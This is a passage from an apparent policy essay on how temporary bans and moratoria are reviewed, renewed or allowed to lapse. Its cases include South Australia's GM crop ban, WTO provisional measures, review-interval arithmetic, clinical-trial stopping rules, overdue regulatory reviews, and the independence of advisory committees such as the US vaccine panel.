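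South Australia fought over whether its ban on genetically modified crops should lapse by default. The ban rested on regulations, which expire after about ten years under a general state law meant to clear away obsolete rules. "It will expire even if nobody does anything," the Greens politician Mark Parnell warned when he introduced the *Genetically Modified Crops Management Regulations (Postponement of Expiry) Bill* (2017). It moved the expiry date from 2019 to 2025, and Parnell expected that any government wanting to lift the ban earlier would then need an act of parliament. The bill passed the upper house by a single vote.

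The government elected in 2018 commissioned an independent review instead of waiting until 2025. The resulting report, *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium* (Anderson, 2019), could consider trade and economic effects but not safety. Anderson estimated that the ban had cost canola growers up to A$33 million between 2004 and 2018, or a little over A$2 million a year. South Australian grain had earned no premium over grain from neighbouring states since 2012. From 2012 to 2017, South Australia sent 72 per cent of its canola exports to the European Union. The share was only one to three percentage points lower in New South Wales and Western Australia, where farmers grew some modified canola.

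This was good evidence on the question the moratorium was meant to answer, and it existed because other states had already lifted their bans. If every state had waited, a reviewer would have had to rely on Canadian evidence and guesswork. The argument for continuation does not account for this drawback of keeping an activity prohibited everywhere.

The government then tried to lift the ban by regulation rather than legislation. The upper house cancelled the regulations in November 2019, March 2020 and April 2020, and each time the minister reissued them. The minister issued the December 2019 version too late for a vote before the Christmas break, so the ban was lifted from 1 January, as Parnell complained in Parliament of South Australia's *Genetically Modified Crops* (2020). The state's grain growers' association warned its members that the ban might return and that they should think carefully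 before planting GM crops. A compromise act settled the matter in May.

That act kept Kangaroo Island free of modified crops with no end date, and the island's main farming body strongly objected. A few grain growers there sold to a Japanese market that paid extra for unmodified canola. But the body wrote that the other 95 per cent of producers might one day want modified pasture plants, and that without a sunset clause "we lose control of our own destiny". Its letter, which appears in the debate recorded in Parliament of South Australia's *Legislative Council* (2020), is a clear statement of the case for lapse. On the mainland, local councils had six months to ask to remain free of the crops, and had to prove that this gave their producers a marketing advantage. Eleven applied and none succeeded, according to Chambers and Partners.

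Tasmania has renewed its ban when deadlines came up. The government markets the island's food as clean and natural, and it extended the ban even though it estimated a net cost, about 70 per cent of which came from running the scheme. The Tasmanian Government's *Tasmanian Gene Technology Policy (2019-2029)* (2019) promises a full review before the ban expires in November 2029.

The comparison cannot show what would have happened under the opposite default, because no state began with it. The states were also not independent cases. Most of the canola from southern New South Wales went through Victoria for crushing or export, and the two governments announced their decisions within a day of each other. The states also differ in what they grow and how they sell it, which may explain Tasmania's choice better than its law does.

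An end date does not remove a restriction that a government wants to keep. South Australia went against its own advisory committee for twelve years, and Tasmania still has its ban. Switzerland's repeated extensions also suggest this. Deadlines seem to have prompted reviews in Victoria and New South Wales, where both panels reported a few months before expiry. In South Australia, however, the decisive review followed an election promise and came six years before the date in the law. Lapse by default probably matters most when a government is divided or wants a restriction to end without voting against it.

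### Provisional measures in trade law

The Australian states answered mainly to their own voters, but a country that blocks imports on health grounds also answers to its trading partners, who have agreed on a rule for restrictions adopted while scientific evidence is still insufficient.

The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, in force since 1995, normally requires governments to base food safety, animal health and plant health measures on a scientific assessment of the risk. Article 5.7 makes an exception where the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient. A government may then act provisionally on the information it has, but it must seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period.

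Article 5.7 sets no date for review, and a measure does not lapse if the government fails to review it. It continues until another member complains, wins and persuades the government to comply, which can take years. The review is due within a reasonable period, which depends on the case. In 1999 WTO appeal judges ruled against Japan, which required exporters to repeat quarantine tests for each variety of certain fruits. They found that Japan had taken too long because the missing information was fairly easy to collect, even though the duty to review had existed for only about four years.

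In a later case about apples, the judges added that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, so a government cannot rely on Article 5.7 merely because scientists are still uncertain.

The rule depends on a government admitting that it has a restriction. In 1999 twelve member states of the European Union, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified products until stricter rules on risk assessment, traceability and labelling were in place. Herzog and Parson report that the EU denied ever having a moratorium and described its position as the "reasonable attitude of a prudent government" facing complex science. Because the EU did not officially have a moratorium, nobody could hold it to a termination condition or a review date. New laws in 2001 and 2003 added procedures for getting past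 a deadlock, and approvals resumed in 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 its panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up, and had caused undue delay in handling applications. The panel treated the moratorium as a way of putting off decisions, not as a health measure in itself, so it did not test the moratorium against Article 5.7. It did test the bans that six member states had placed on products already approved for the whole EU. These bans failed because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the products, so there was enough evidence for a proper risk assessment.

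The panel reasoned that uncertain or changing science does not entitle a government to put off deciding. The government may refuse an application, or approve it with conditions and reconsider later, but it has to give an answer. Approvals since then have come slowly, and when Herzog and Parson wrote, nine member states still blocked farmers from growing the crops.

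## How often to review, and what should bring a review forward

The WTO rule on provisional measures requires a review within a reasonable period but doesn't specify a number. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University count at least 20 US federal statutes that set an interval for agencies to review their rules, such as four, five, eight or ten years, and at least 20 more that only call for reviews "periodically" or "from time to time". The statutes that set an interval typically gave no reason for choosing it.

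### A formula for the interval

Each review takes money, experts' time and legislators' attention, which is a reason to hold few reviews. But a longer gap between reviews also leaves an outdated rule in force for longer. A simple model balances these two drawbacks.

Let *c* be the cost of one review, *λ* the number of times a year that knowledge changes enough to make the rule outdated, and *L* the yearly loss while an outdated rule stays in force. Reviewing every *T* years costs *c*/*T* a year. A change can come at any point between two reviews, so on average it waits half the interval for the next one and causes a loss of *L* × *T*/2 in the meantime. Multiplying by *λ* gives the loss per year, so:

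Yearly cost ≈ *c*/*T* + *λLT*/2

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/*λL*)

Suppose a review costs $2 million, an outdated rule costs $10 million a year, and knowledge changes about once in ten years, so that *λ* is 0.1. The best interval is two years. If knowledge changes every two years (*λ* = 0.5), the best interval is about eleven months. Because of the square root, when knowledge changes five times as often, reviews should be only a little more than twice as frequent. Bennear and Wiener propose a stronger response, in which the frequency of reviews rises in direct proportion to the rate of change.

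A somewhat wrong interval adds little cost. In the first example, the total cost is $2 million a year at the best interval, $2.5 million if reviews come every year or every four years, and much higher if they come every ten years. The formula is an approximation that works badly when several changes are likely between reviews, because it counts each change separately even though a rule that is already outdated can hardly become outdated again.

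The model also leaves out a good deal:

- Nobody knows *λ* or *L* when a moratorium begins. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, suggests a way around this in ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021). An agency can set only the first review date and choose the next one at each review, when it knows more. Rapid change, doubtful original estimates and a stream of petitions or new evidence favour a shorter interval. A heavy workload, or people who have made plans around the rule, favour a longer one.
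- Reviews take time, and so does changing the law. The European review of neonicotinoids took almost three years. In the first example, a two-year delay before each change takes effect would add $2 million a year, doubling the total. Reviewing more often would not remove that cost.
- Reviewers need something to read. European Commission guidelines say that an evaluation should normally wait for three full years of data.
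- A rule can be outdated because it is too strict or because it is too weak, and the two losses may differ greatly.

The model also assumes that a review never makes things worse. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* points out that a badly done review can lead to disruptive changes that leave the public worse off.

### Repeated reviews and mistaken endings

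Suppose that a restriction is still needed, and that each review independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly lifting it for good. The chance that it is wrongly lifted is then about 40 per cent over ten reviews (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64 per cent over twenty. A committee that wrongly keeps a restriction can correct the mistake at the next review, but it may be unable to reverse a mistaken lifting, so frequent reviews bias the outcome towards lifting.

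The formula can include this risk as an extra cost of every review. If wrongly ending a moratorium would do $40 million of harm, a 5 per cent chance of doing so adds $2 million to the review's own $2 million cost, and the best interval in the first example rises from two years to 2.8. With $400 million of harm, it rises to 6.6 years. But reviewing less often is a crude protection, because it also delays every useful change. Medical statisticians found a better answer to the same problem.

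Researchers comparing two treatments in a clinical trial conventionally accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. That standard suits a single analysis at the end. Researchers also want to check the results along the way, so that they can stop giving patients the worse treatment, but each check adds to the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly this risk grows with repeated checks when the two treatments are equally good.

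| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive if each look uses the 5% level | Stricter level at each look that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Ten looks produce a false positive 19 per cent of the time, less than the 40 per cent above, because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. Even so, a researcher who never stops looking will eventually find a difference that does not exist. Researchers can limit this risk by requiring stronger evidence at each look and deciding in advance how many looks there will be. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an example, one drug combination did better at the fifth look, and the difference was significant at the ordinary 5 per cent level but not at the stricter one. He called the result interesting but inconclusive. Many trials at the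 time had no rule for stopping early, including 22 of the 38 cancer trials whose organisers answered his question about it.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) explains how statisticians have since refined the method. A popular scheme sets very strict thresholds at first, when there are few data, and relaxes them almost to the usual level by the end. Another spreads the 5 per cent risk of a false positive over the course of the trial, which allows the looks to come at irregular times. A board of outsiders usually sees the interim results and advises whether to stop, using the thresholds as a guide but not a binding rule. A Brazilian trial of surgery to remove clots after a stroke planned looks when a quarter, a half and three quarters of its 690 patients had completed follow-up. It stopped at the first look because the evidence was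 well past the threshold set for that point.

Lifting a moratorium is like stopping a clinical trial early, because people review a growing body of evidence repeatedly and may be unable to reverse a premature decision. As in trials, drafters can set the standard for lifting before the evidence comes in and make it stricter for early reviews. The more reviews they plan, the stricter the standard needs to be at each. Keeping the overall risk of lifting the moratorium by mistake at 5 per cent across ten independent reviews would mean a risk of about half a per cent at each.

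The analogy with a trial is less exact than the arithmetic makes it look. Nobody can measure a committee's error rate, and a committee weighs many studies of different kinds, whereas a trial counts one main outcome. Meta-analysis, which pools all the trials of a treatment and is often redone as new ones appear, is a closer parallel, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* adapts the corrections to it. But a technology may change between reviews, so that a later committee is answering a new question. Many moratoria also lack the planned end that a trial has. The same article describes an open-ended test, devised by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, under which a trial might never reach a decision. A moratorium with no end date and an extremely strict standard for lifting could likewise continue indefinitely.

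Drafters can ease the conflict by checking often but only rarely considering whether to lift the moratorium. A committee might report every year on new techniques, gaps in the definitions and reasons to tighten the restriction, but be allowed to recommend ending it only in every third or fifth report, and only on stronger evidence. Israel has a roughly similar system, with annual reports and renewal votes every four or five years, although the Knesset has no special standard of evidence for letting its law lapse.

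### Early triggers

Knowledge does not change at a steady rate. CRISPR gene editing, for example, spread around the world between two review conferences of the biological weapons treaty. An early trigger is an event, named in advance, that forces a review before the scheduled date. For it to work without further negotiation, the event must be clearly defined, somebody must be responsible for deciding whether it has happened, and there must be a deadline for what follows.

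| Event | Who decides that it has happened | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft accident in the United States | Hardly anyone needs to | The National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and the transport department answers each recommendation sent to it within 90 days |
| A petition to add a species to the US endangered list or remove it | The wildlife agency, normally within 90 days, by judging whether the petition contains substantial evidence | A review of the species, with a finding within a year of the petition |
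| An EU government considers suspending a medicine because of new safety data | That government | A committee of the EU's medicines agency recommends what to do, normally within 60 days |
| A community asks to hunt more whales, or the condition of the stock changes | The whaling commission, with its Scientific Committee's advice | The limit no longer renews automatically |

The American air accident system works partly because nobody can dispute that a plane has crashed and partly because its investigators have been independent of the transport department since 1975. At a London conference, Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT, counted the 1975 reform among the successes of adaptive policy, according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016). He also argued that regulators often need "clearly defined trigger events" before the public will accept a change of course. But an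 accident is a poor trigger for reviewing a moratorium meant to prevent the first accident.

The petition system for endangered species can respond to events that nobody foresaw, since anyone may submit evidence, but officials have to screen every petition. The wildlife agencies have often missed their deadlines, and conservation groups have sued them over it.

Good triggers allow longer gaps between scheduled reviews. If triggers catch three quarters of the important changes as they happen, scheduled reviews need to catch only the remaining quarter, and the best interval in the first example doubles from two years to four. The yearly total, including the cost of triggered reviews, falls from $2 million to about $1.15 million.

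Triggers can make the problem of repeated looks worse, though. People who want a restriction lifted will petition when the latest studies favour them, and some of those studies will be flukes. A review triggered this way should apply at least as strict a standard for lifting the restriction as a scheduled review would. Drafters can be more relaxed about triggers that lead only to tightening, because the harm from a mistaken tightening is usually easier to undo.

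Drafters should also be wary of letting an official bring a review forward at will. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised a review halfway through. The EPA had until April 2018 to decide whether to keep its part of the standards. It decided to keep them in January 2017, a week before President Trump took office. His administration reopened the question within two months and weakened the standards in 2020. No outside event had forced the early decision, so opponents could easily portray it as a manoeuvre.

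### Whether promised reviews happen on time

The calculations so far assume that reviews happen on schedule. Bennear and Wiener found that American agencies carry them out inconsistently. Agency staff told them that reviews were more likely when a statute required them and set a clear interval. Agencies lacked people and money, had other duties, disliked criticising their own past work, and sometimes worried about unsettling the businesses they regulate. Bennear and Wiener considered the reviews of air quality and the national dietary guidelines among the best established, and noted that both have expert advisory committees. The air-quality reviews have still often missed their deadlines.

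Other American review laws have done worse. A 1980 law requires agencies to reconsider rules that burden small businesses, but over its first 25 years most agencies reviewed only a small percentage of those rules. A 1996 law requires banking regulators to look for outdated rules. Thirty years later, Congress's auditors found that the regulators had not adopted practices for deciding which rules to analyse first, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Say Banking Agencies Have Trouble Uncovering Outdated Rules* (2026).

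The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) found review clauses in 32 of the 34 recent EU laws it examined. Of 85 reviews due between 2013 and 2016 in four departments of the European Commission, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and just over 16 months for full evaluations. The Commission rarely told the European Parliament or the national governments why. Some delays arose because member states had been slow to apply the laws or report on them.

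The wording of the clauses also caused trouble. Some required a "review", others a "review of the functioning and effectiveness" or a "report on the results of the application", and the EU institutions had no agreed definitions of these terms. The interval was not clearly related to the kind of work required. One law required a full evaluation after three years, while another allowed ten years for a simpler report on implementation.

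A completed review may still go unused. In November 2013, a European Commission review of its vehicle rules warned that the official emissions test might not reflect real driving. Two months later, the analysis supporting a proposal to cut vehicle emissions took no account of the warning. The Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in September 2015.

Many British regulations come with a legal duty to complete a post-implementation review within five years, but departments often miss the deadline. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's work on regulation, reported that departments completed 72 per cent of these reviews on time between 2016 and 2018. The rate fell below 40 per cent in the two years before September 2021, partly because of COVID-19, according to the committee's *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021). The environmental watchdog found that the environment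 department had missed or been late with 49 of its 56 required reviews, and that the other seven were not yet due, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*.

Since 2025 the committee has published each department's backlog, and its chairman has written to the senior civil servants responsible. The number of overdue reviews fell from over 80 in April 2025 to 47 in December. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) explained that the number was still 47 the following May because new reviews were falling overdue. Gibson's *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (2026) reported that 40 were overdue in November 2026, even though departments get a reminder a year before each deadline. Since May the transport department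 had finished seven of its nine overdue reviews, but four others had become overdue. The environment department was up to date.

Publicity may have helped reduce the backlog. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, attributes Australia's nearly perfect record to the prime minister's interest in reviews and the naming of late departments, and notes that British departments face no penalty for skipping them. But British ministers were also trying to cut the burden of regulation on business over the same period, which may have contributed to the fall in the backlog. A count of overdue reviews also doesn't measure their quality or effect. In *From review to reform* (2026), the Regulatory Policy Committee says it has seen many reviews recommend a well-supported change that nobody then made.

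Anyone who writes a five-year review into a moratorium should expect it to take at least six years, and longer if nobody outside government is tracking the deadline.

### Planned adaptive regulation

Scholars of risk call rules that are designed to change "planned adaptive regulation". The IRGC report uses a definition from Lawrence McCray of MIT, under which such a rule includes a plan for reassessing the evidence and deciding again, together with targeted research to fill gaps in knowledge. The research requirement makes it more demanding than an ordinary review clause. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the conference that the push for research is often the weak part of existing systems, even for American air-quality standards.

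He also gave metal casting as an example of what happens without a plan. When casting was poorly understood, regulators required manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. He feared that regulators would do the same to 3D-printed metal parts and lose many of the technique's benefits.

According to Oye, established firms have reason to resist such plans because they have already adapted to the existing rules, like predictability, and fear that revisions will only make the rules stricter. Regulators prefer to keep standards they fought hard to win, and worry that frequent changes will look arbitrary and encourage calls for deregulation. These objections matter when choosing the interval between reviews, because each review unsettles people who have to plan years ahead. Setting the dates, questions and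 standard of evidence in advance removes some of that uncertainty.

European drug regulators have tested another approach, called adaptive pathways. They first approve a medicine for the patients likely to benefit most, collect data on those patients, and then decide whether to widen the approval. A moratorium could end in similar stages, with a few supervised projects allowed before general permission. If lifting it proved to be a mistake, officials could stop a few projects far more easily than a whole industry.

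The research requirement matters even more for a moratorium than for most rules, because a ban can stop the research that would show whether the ban is needed. Less research makes *λ* smaller in the formula, and the best interval between reviews becomes longer because reviewers have little new to consider. Drafters can raise *λ* by funding research that the ban allows, and they can time the first review to follow the results. Switzerland funded such research on genetically modified crops, but its moratorium first came up for renewal before the results were ready.

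## What keeps a review honest

A review is honest if different evidence could have changed its conclusion. The conclusion may still be wrong, or may suit the reviewers, as the verdict at Asilomar did. One way to check is to ask the reviewers beforehand which findings would reverse their advice. If they can't name any, somebody has probably already made the decision.

No law can make reviewers open-minded. But drafters can decide who the reviewers are, what they must answer and what happens to their report.

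### Who sits on the committee

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which the NIH set up to oversee the research after Asilomar, later had to judge proposals to put altered DNA into patients. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had done so in two people with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, in breach of American rules. His university's ethics board had difficulty reviewing the experiment. Cook-Deegan argues that a local board struggles to stand up to a local star who brings in money and publicity, while a national committee can call on the country's best experts and worry less about the effects on one campus.

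In 1984 the committee set up a working group under the ethicist LeRoy Walters, which wrote more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing gene therapy. By the end of 1996 the committee had considered 149 proposals. Walters later suggested why the process could challenge even the most famous researchers. The right-hand column gives a plausible reading of how each feature helps.

| Feature | What it guards against |
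|---|---|
| Open meetings, with regular press coverage | Advice that ignores what the members heard |
| Experts who know the field but are not direct competitors of the applicant | Blocking a rival, or learning from the rival's plans |
| Members from law, ethics, public policy and consumer advocacy as well as biology and medicine | Assumptions that all the specialists share |
| Rotation of members | Growing too close to the people under review |
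| Outside consultants for particular proposals | Gaps in the members' knowledge |
| Frequent revision of the list of questions | Questions that the science has overtaken |

Walters was praising a process he had helped to run, and nobody has tested which of these features mattered most. The process also took time and duplicated the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviewed the same proposals in private. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee as redundant. After protests he kept it, with 15 members instead of 25, to discuss new kinds of experiment in public. In 2019 the NIH ended its review of individual gene therapy proposals, renamed the committee and broadened its subject.

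The influenza researchers who paused their own work in 2012 had almost none of these safeguards. Laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. In January about forty researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, partly to allow time "to explain the public health benefits of this work", so they already assumed that the benefits were worth explaining. They extended the halt indefinitely in March and ended it in January 2013.

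Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch work, said all 40 people who had signed the letter announcing the moratorium also signed the one ending it, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. It is not surprising that they agreed, since they were deciding whether to resume their own field's work. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson called the year "an academic exercise of self-justification" in a commentary that Herzog and Parson quote. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, complained that handpicked panellists had dominated the official meetings and that nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Fouchier expected to restart part of his work within weeks, although the American government had not finished its own rules.

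The year did some good. An editorial in *Nature* regretted the lack of an independent assessment but credited the moratorium with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of laboratory precautions. The researchers also knew the virus better than most of their critics did, and their conclusion may have been right, but it is hard to see how they could have reached the opposite one. Herzog and Parson think the moratorium failed even to reassure people. Many observers thought the researchers had consulted too few outsiders, and that impression helped bring about the government's broader pause in 2014.

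### Protection from dismissal

Choosing good members does little if an official can replace them for giving unwelcome advice. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct or neglect, let members give such advice safely. The committee that advises the American government on vaccines had no effective protection of this kind.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should receive which vaccines. Its advice has unusual force. According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), a federal programme buys children's vaccines from a list the committee draws up, and veterans' benefits follow its schedule. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, removed all 17 members.

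Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee, but researchers found that members' reported conflicts had declined for 25 years and were at historic lows by 2024, according to AJMC (2026). WBHM's *5 new members added to CDC vaccine advisory panel* reported that officials had vetted the dismissed members to make sure they would not profit directly from any vote. The health department also objected that the Biden administration had appointed 13 of the 17 members in the previous year, which would have stopped the new administration from choosing a majority until 2028, according to BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee*.

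Kennedy's new members met in June, September and December 2025 and voted, among other changes, to weaken the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. In January 2026 the department revised the whole childhood schedule without consulting even the new committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*. The number of routine childhood vaccines fell from 17 to 11.

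The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and they had standing partly because Kennedy had also removed their representatives from the committee's working groups, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the law requiring advisory committees to be balanced. Only about six of the 15 new members had any meaningful experience with vaccines, according to History of Vaccines. Murphy suspended 13 of the appointments, the new members' votes and the shortened childhood schedule.

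The ruling concerned how Kennedy had chosen the new members and did not bring the old ones back. The committee no longer had enough members to vote. By 6 October 2026, when an appeals court heard the case, the committee had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the appeal concerned only the 13 appointments, and that one of the judges said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed the block.

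The gap has affected people on both sides of the argument. Reuters' *COVID Shots, Newer Vaccines in Limbo After Court Dinged Kennedy’s Advisory Panel* (2026) warned that Americans might face the next winter without clear guidance on COVID-19 and updated flu vaccines. The ruling also cast doubt on a treatment Kennedy's appointees had recommended, a new antibody that protects infants against a respiratory virus. Health insurers softened the effect by promising to cover, through the end of 2026, every vaccine the committee had recommended as of 1 September 2025, according to ARY News' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo*.

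The department's complaint about 2028 is the best argument against protecting members. One government could pack a committee and leave its successor stuck with it. Staggered terms reduce the problem. If members served four years and a quarter of the terms ended each year, a new government would fill half the seats in its first two years and reach a majority in its third. No government could fill 13 of 17 seats in a single year unless many members left early. Each party would still have to tolerate some of the other's appointees for a while, and it is discouraging that both parties' appointees have emptied CASAC, the air-quality committee.

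A government can weaken a committee even when its members have secure terms. The health department could bypass its vaccine advisers in January 2026 because they had no power to stop it. The department also writes the committee's charter, renews it every two years, and changed the wording at the April 2026 renewal, according to Georgetown CCF's *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026). A government can also take away a committee's budget, which is how the Ethics Advisory Board ended. A law that protects the members therefore also needs to protect their remit and budget, and to require officials to consult them.

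### Questions and criteria fixed in advance

Even secure and independent reviewers can drift towards the answer they expected by deciding which evidence counts after they have seen it. Similarly, scientists can try several analyses and report the most striking, and journals have tended to favour striking results. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, describe how these practices have distorted the psychological literature.

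In a Registered Report, researchers submit their question and method before they have any results. Referees review the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of these reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers picked at random. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

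Filing a plan in advance may help less without a journal's promise to publish. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared ordinary psychology papers with a group that mixed Registered Reports and papers with only a filed plan. The share of positive results was 79 per cent in the ordinary papers and 64 per cent in the mixed group, where the typical reported effect was less than half as large. The two comparisons used different samples, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

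Neither comparison was a controlled experiment, because the researchers chose the format themselves. They may have used Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubted, and many of the reports repeated earlier studies to check their results. These factors probably explain only part of the gap, since psychologists' hypotheses can hardly be correct 96 per cent of the time.

If nearly every published paper confirms its hypothesis, even a fair committee will learn little from the literature. The bias could exaggerate either harms or benefits, depending on which the studies set out to find. Whoever funds research during a moratorium could require Registered Reports for the studies most likely to decide the outcome.

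The case for setting a review's criteria in advance is less certain, because the psychologists compared papers, not committees. But committees face a similar temptation to change their standard after seeing the evidence, and a written standard is harder to change quietly. It also lets outsiders see when decision-makers add a condition, as the whaling commission did after its scientists had produced a method for setting safe catches.

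Drafters cannot foresee everything, however, and their criteria may not suit later techniques. Cook-Deegan gives an example from the 1990s. Several countries had banned inherited genetic changes, with gene splicing in mind. Researchers then proposed a way to help women whose mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a genetic disease. They would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a healthy donor's egg, without splicing any genes. A daughter born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the technique was probably a crime in Germany, and only parliament could change that. The American committee had said only that it would "not at present entertain" proposals for inherited changes, so it could have reopened the question by announcing a change of policy.

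Registered Reports offer a reasonable compromise by allowing unplanned analyses that are labelled as such. Reviewers of a moratorium could likewise go beyond their original questions if they said so, and readers could judge the additions more sceptically.

### Separating facts from values

Some of the questions put to reviewers are not scientific. In January 2002 a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning*. The panel, chaired by the Stanford biologist Irving Weissman, deliberately left out the ethics of cloning a person and examined the experience with animals. Most cloned embryos had died, many newborn clones were abnormal, and the pregnancies endangered the mothers. The panel concluded that cloning to produce children was dangerous and likely to fail, and that Congress should ban it.

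The panel also proposed that scientists review the evidence within five years. It said Congress should reconsider the ban only if both that review found the technique likely to be safe and effective and a broad national dialogue on the social, religious and ethical issues suggested that reconsideration was justified.

Considering only safety let the panel reach a clear conclusion that people with very different moral views could accept. The bioethics commission that advised President Clinton in 1997 had tried to cover the ethics as well. Herzog and Parson report that its members had difficulty agreeing and ended up relying mainly on the risks to the child. The President's Council on Bioethics also considered the ethics in 2002 and split three ways over cloning embryos for research.

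The restriction to safety had drawbacks too. The panel's second condition named no one to organise the dialogue and gave no date or test for it, so it would have been easy to ignore or argue about forever. The advice was also not neutral, even though it left out the ethics. The panel supported cloning embryos to obtain stem cells because of its medical promise. Somebody who thinks it wrong to destroy an embryo would say that the panel had counted the benefits and left out the main harm. Herzog and Parson point out that concrete risks tend to shrink as the science improves. A ban justified only by danger will then lose its justification, even if most people objected for another reason. Congress never enacted the proposal, so nobody knows how the two conditions would have worked together.

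Reviewers can't keep facts and values entirely apart, because deciding how strong the evidence has to be is partly a value judgement. The two CASAC panels that disagreed about soot differed mostly over this. Reviewers can therefore give conditional advice, such as "if you want to be nearly certain that no harm will follow, keep the restriction; if you would accept a small risk, allow a few supervised trials." The decision-maker then has to choose the standard openly. Conditional advice can also take account of dangers that are hard to measure. Herzog and Parson suspect that even the critics of the influenza research trusted numerical risk estimates too much, since nobody can reliably quantify carelessness or deliberate misuse.

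### A duty to respond

A decision-maker who dislikes a report usually doesn't have to respond to it. In 1988 an American health official halted federal funding for research that transplanted fetal tissue into patients with Parkinson's disease until a panel had answered ten questions. The NIH director's advisory committee accepted the panel's recommendations, but the health secretary rejected the use of tissue from elective abortions. In 1994 another panel wrote guidelines for funding embryo research. The same advisory committee endorsed them, and within hours President Clinton rejected one recommendation without mentioning the others.

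A duty to respond requires the decision-maker to answer a review's findings in public by a deadline. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain any important departure from the advice of its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. In Britain, ministers have three months to respond in Parliament to Animal Sentience Committee reports. Decision-makers can still reject the advice, but they have to give reasons, which opponents can attack and a court can sometimes review.

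Officials may meet a duty to respond to the committee's recommendations with a page of stock phrases. Requiring them to answer each recommendation separately, and to say what evidence would change their answer, would make that harder. A more serious problem is that there is more reason to capture a committee whose advice is hard to ignore, as the fights over CASAC and the vaccine committee suggest. Giving a committee more influence without protecting its members may therefore make its advice less honest.

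### Published dissent and independent money

If a committee publishes only its agreed conclusion, readers can't tell whether the decision was easy or close. In March 2012, the US biosecurity advisory board reversed its earlier advice that two journals leave key details out of papers on altered H5N1 viruses, and it disclosed how its members had voted. All of them favoured publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, but they split 12 to 6 on certain details of the Dutch paper. One member, Michael Osterholm, said nearly a year later that his concerns had not changed. He supported the research and trusted the two laboratories, but feared that less careful laboratories would use the details.

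If a review allows minority reports, officials can quote whichever side they prefer, and members may give up on finding common ground. Minority reports still seem worthwhile when the decision is hard to reverse, because dissent by a third of the members is a reason for caution that an agreed statement would hide.

Reviewers also depend on whoever pays for the research they read. The NIH funded both H5N1 studies, hosted one of the main meetings about them, and later paid for Gryphon's risk assessment. This does not mean the assessment was biased. Funders with a stake in the result do not always get the answer they want, as the manufacturers' field trials of neonicotinoids showed. But their funding can influence which questions researchers ask, and it gives critics an easy reason to dismiss any reassuring result.

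Switzerland handled this better by funding research on modified crops through its national science foundation, which had no commercial interest in them. Public money does not guarantee neutrality, as the NIH's several roles show, and companies often own the best data. A moratorium law could require companies to hand over their data as a condition of any future approval and let an independent funder choose who analyses it.

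### Safeguards that conflict

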